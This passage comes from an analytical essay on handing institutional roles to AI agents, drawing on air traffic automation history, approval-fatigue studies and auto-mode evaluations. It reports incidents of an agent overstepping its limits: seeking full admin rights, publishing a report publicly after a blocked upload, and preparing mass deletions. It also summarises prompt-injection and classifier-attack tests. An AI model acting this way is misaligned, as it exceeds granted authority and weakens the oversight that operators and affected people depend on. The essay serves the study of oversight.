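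The same thing could happen in a benefits office. Suppose the office lets an agent correct claimants' bank details but not approve payments. The agent could still send money to the wrong person by entering the wrong account. Managers therefore have to work out what an agent could do with all its permissions together, because they can't learn this from a list of its duties.

An agent may also try to use more authority than its task needs. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, it tried to assume a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode blocked the attempt.

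Dividing up a role can leave its parts disconnected, as happened with NextGen's programs. California ISO's agents share information through a common coordinating program, but they all work on outage review. If an institution gave separate agents to departments that rely on each other's decisions, someone would have to be responsible for how those decisions fit together. A single agent with the whole role might notice conflicts between departments that narrower agents would miss, but its mistakes could affect every department.

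### How closely people check

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Critics of AERA predicted something similar for controllers, and there is now data on approval fatigue from real use.

In early 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people supervise Claude Code. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, about 20 percent of the time, people who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approving each step. People with at least 750 sessions did so more than 40 percent of the time. But experienced users also interrupted it more often. They did so in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions (a turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user).

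These users seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and intervening when necessary. That may be a sensible use of their attention, but the interruption rate doesn't show whether they interrupted at the right moments or were watching the rest of the time. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces part of the study, adds another explanation, which is that manual approval was the default and some people may simply have been changing the settings to suit themselves.

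By August 2026, users were approving 97 percent of Claude Code's requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. Better evidence comes from an experiment Anthropic commissioned, in which 1,053 paid testers each saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

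The testers also rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic reports how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, so the other combinations follow by subtraction:

| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. If the testers and auto mode had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught 13.6 percent of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or about 16. They caught six, which suggests that people and software tended to miss the same commands. An institution that multiplied the two failure rates would overestimate how safe the combination was.

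The testers weren't working on their own projects, and nothing bad would happen to them if they approved the command. An official who has to answer for a decision might check more carefully. The students who watched for aircraft conflicts in 1989 did much better, but they knew what to look for, while these testers didn't know what the experiment was measuring.

People do seem to pay more attention to some decisions. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes. Some have probably just changed their minds, but they are at least considering what the agent intends to do. This fits MITRE's idea of turning the controller into a traffic manager. An official who sets the rules for a group of cases and investigates unusual ones may be more useful than one who presses "approve" 300 times a day.

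Checking agents with other AI systems has its own problem. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving agent are weakening.

### Requirements when code is cheap

Rewriting software as often as IBM did for ISSS would now be far cheaper because AI can write much of the code. Anthropic said in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). Beyond AI companies, Anthropic reports in its economic research that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

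Faster coding would have helped the FAA settle some of its undecided requirements, such as the format of the electronic flight strips. A small team could now build several working versions and let controllers try them within weeks. People often find out what they want by using something, so building versions quickly can help them decide sooner.

It would not have settled which radar rooms the FAA should merge, because that was partly a political question. It also would not have made the three-second limit on downtime easier to test.

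The effect on a more ordinary project depends on how much of the work was programming. Suppose an agency takes ten weeks to change its software: two to agree on what it wants, five to write the code and three to test it with staff. If AI cuts the writing to half a week, the change takes

2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5 weeks.

Making the programming ten times as fast makes the whole change less than twice as fast. If managers then ask for two changes instead of one, the work takes 11 weeks, including ten weeks of deciding and testing. Cheaper code could make requirements creep worse, because the price of new code used to be a reason to refuse optional features.

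Companies that use agents heavily still depend on people to check the results. Anthropic describes how Nuro, one of its customers, runs agents overnight to improve their scores on chosen measures, then has people review the changes in the morning. This works well if the measures capture what the engineers want, but if they leave something out, the agents may spend the night improving the wrong thing. Similarly, an air traffic agent could avoid every loss of separation in a test while giving unsafe clearances.

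AI can write tests as well. But if an agent misunderstands a request and writes both the program and its tests, the program may pass them despite the mistake. Someone who knows what the institution wanted has to check the tests too.

The practitioners on Khuhro's panel found it easier to get a model most of the way to being useful than to make it fit for daily operation. They also advised against continually retraining a model on live grid data, because operators need to be able to validate it and reproduce its results.

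### Agents that improvise

AERA's designers had to anticipate the situations their software would face, but today's agents can often handle situations nobody described to them. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Tasks that long usually involve obstacles that nobody listed in advance.

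One of the main objections to automating a whole role was that software would do the routine work and leave people with the exceptions. That objection is weaker now because AI agents can handle some of those exceptions. A program from the 1980s would have rejected a benefits claim that arrived with a rambling letter instead of the right form, but a current agent can read the letter and work out what the claimant needs.

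Agents still need local knowledge. Khuhro gives the example of an operator who asks which outages affect "COI". On the western grid this means the California-Oregon Intertie, a major power link, but a general-purpose chatbot may interpret it as a certificate of insurance. Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory told the same panel that language models sometimes invent types of data. He also warned that out-of-date information could cause an agent to give wrong answers and possibly lead to cascading failures. AERA's conflict probe had a similar weakness because it relied on controllers to enter every change to a flight plan.

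Improvising also creates a danger that AERA did not have. AERA could have sent a bad clearance, but if someone had blocked that clearance, the software would not have looked for another way to reach the pilot. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode stopped it. Claude was apparently still trying to finish its assigned task, so the persistence that makes an agent useful can also lead it to exceed its limits.

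On September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that addresses this problem. Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, 2026). *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that models also may not expand their own goals or resist shutdown by authorized people. Any agents they delegate work to must observe the same limits.

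Microsoft had not yet used the draft code to train its models. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the company planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 and use it to guide development from 2027. For now, the code describes how Microsoft wants its models to behave but is not evidence that they will.

The rule about failing a task is also harder to apply than it sounds, because the agent has to know whether an action was blocked because of its method or its result. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the same job. This is fine if the problem was the method, such as deleting a whole folder to get rid of one file. If the problem was the result, such as confidential data leaving the company, any other way of achieving it breaks the rule too.

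An agent that follows Microsoft's rule will leave some tasks unfinished, so the institution needs people who can take them over. If the institution has cut those people's jobs because the agent usually finishes its tasks, it will be in much the same position as an AERA center whose computers had failed.

### Decisions that can be reversed

Institutions often have more time to correct a mistake than air traffic controllers do. California ISO starts planning some outages 90 to 120 days ahead, and later reviews can catch mistakes that earlier ones missed. Programmers can usually restore an old version of their code. An agency can also make its decisions easier to reverse, for example by holding a payment for two days or suspending an account instead of deleting it. In these cases, an institution can reasonably give an agent more freedom than an air traffic agency could.

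But a reversible mistake stays in place until someone notices it. Suppose an agent decides 10,000 benefit claims a month and gets 1 percent of them wrong, refusing 50 people who qualify and paying 50 who don't. Only the 50 people it wrongly refuses have a reason to complain, so managers who rely on complaints will see at most half of the errors. Some of the damage may also be permanent, because a back payment doesn't return a home that someone has already lost.

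Agents can also do a lot of damage before anyone reacts. During a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of running software and prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

Grid operators have much less time once an outage is under way, and Khuhro writes that a single wrong recommendation can cascade into a blackout. The same agent might therefore safely have more authority over a request for next month than over one for the next hour.

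### The case for wider autonomy

Supporters of wider autonomy can argue that institutions lose little by dropping a human check that rarely works. Anthropic found that, among Claude Code sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. At business customers that adopted auto mode, its users also completed about 25 percent more code changes.

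Anthropic's earlier study concluded that people were giving models less freedom than the models could handle. jc-aiwiki reports that the longest stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests users were gradually learning to trust abilities the models already had.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when people use it for longer. The comparison of flagged sessions is also weaker evidence than the experiment with testers, because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work. An AI model graded the harm.

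The security results are encouraging but limited. An outside company ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, hiding malicious instructions in material that the agent would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate for such attacks below

3 / 720 = 0.4 percent.

But ten runs of the same scenario are not independent. If we count only the 72 scenarios, the limit is about 4 percent. The company had also designed the attacks against an older Claude model, so someone who targeted the current ones might do better. In a separate test, the AI safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier directly. Even after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier, it missed 7 percent of the attacks.

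Even if auto mode is safer than manual approval for programmers, that result doesn't transfer directly to a public agency. A programmer who turns on auto mode mostly risks their own work and can turn it off again, but a benefits claimant doesn't choose the agent and can't stop it. So in addition to any checks in the software, the agency needs a way for claimants to challenge decisions and enough staff to hear those challenges.

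Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The experiment with testers suggests that this will help only if reviews are rare enough and reviewers have enough time to read what they are approving.
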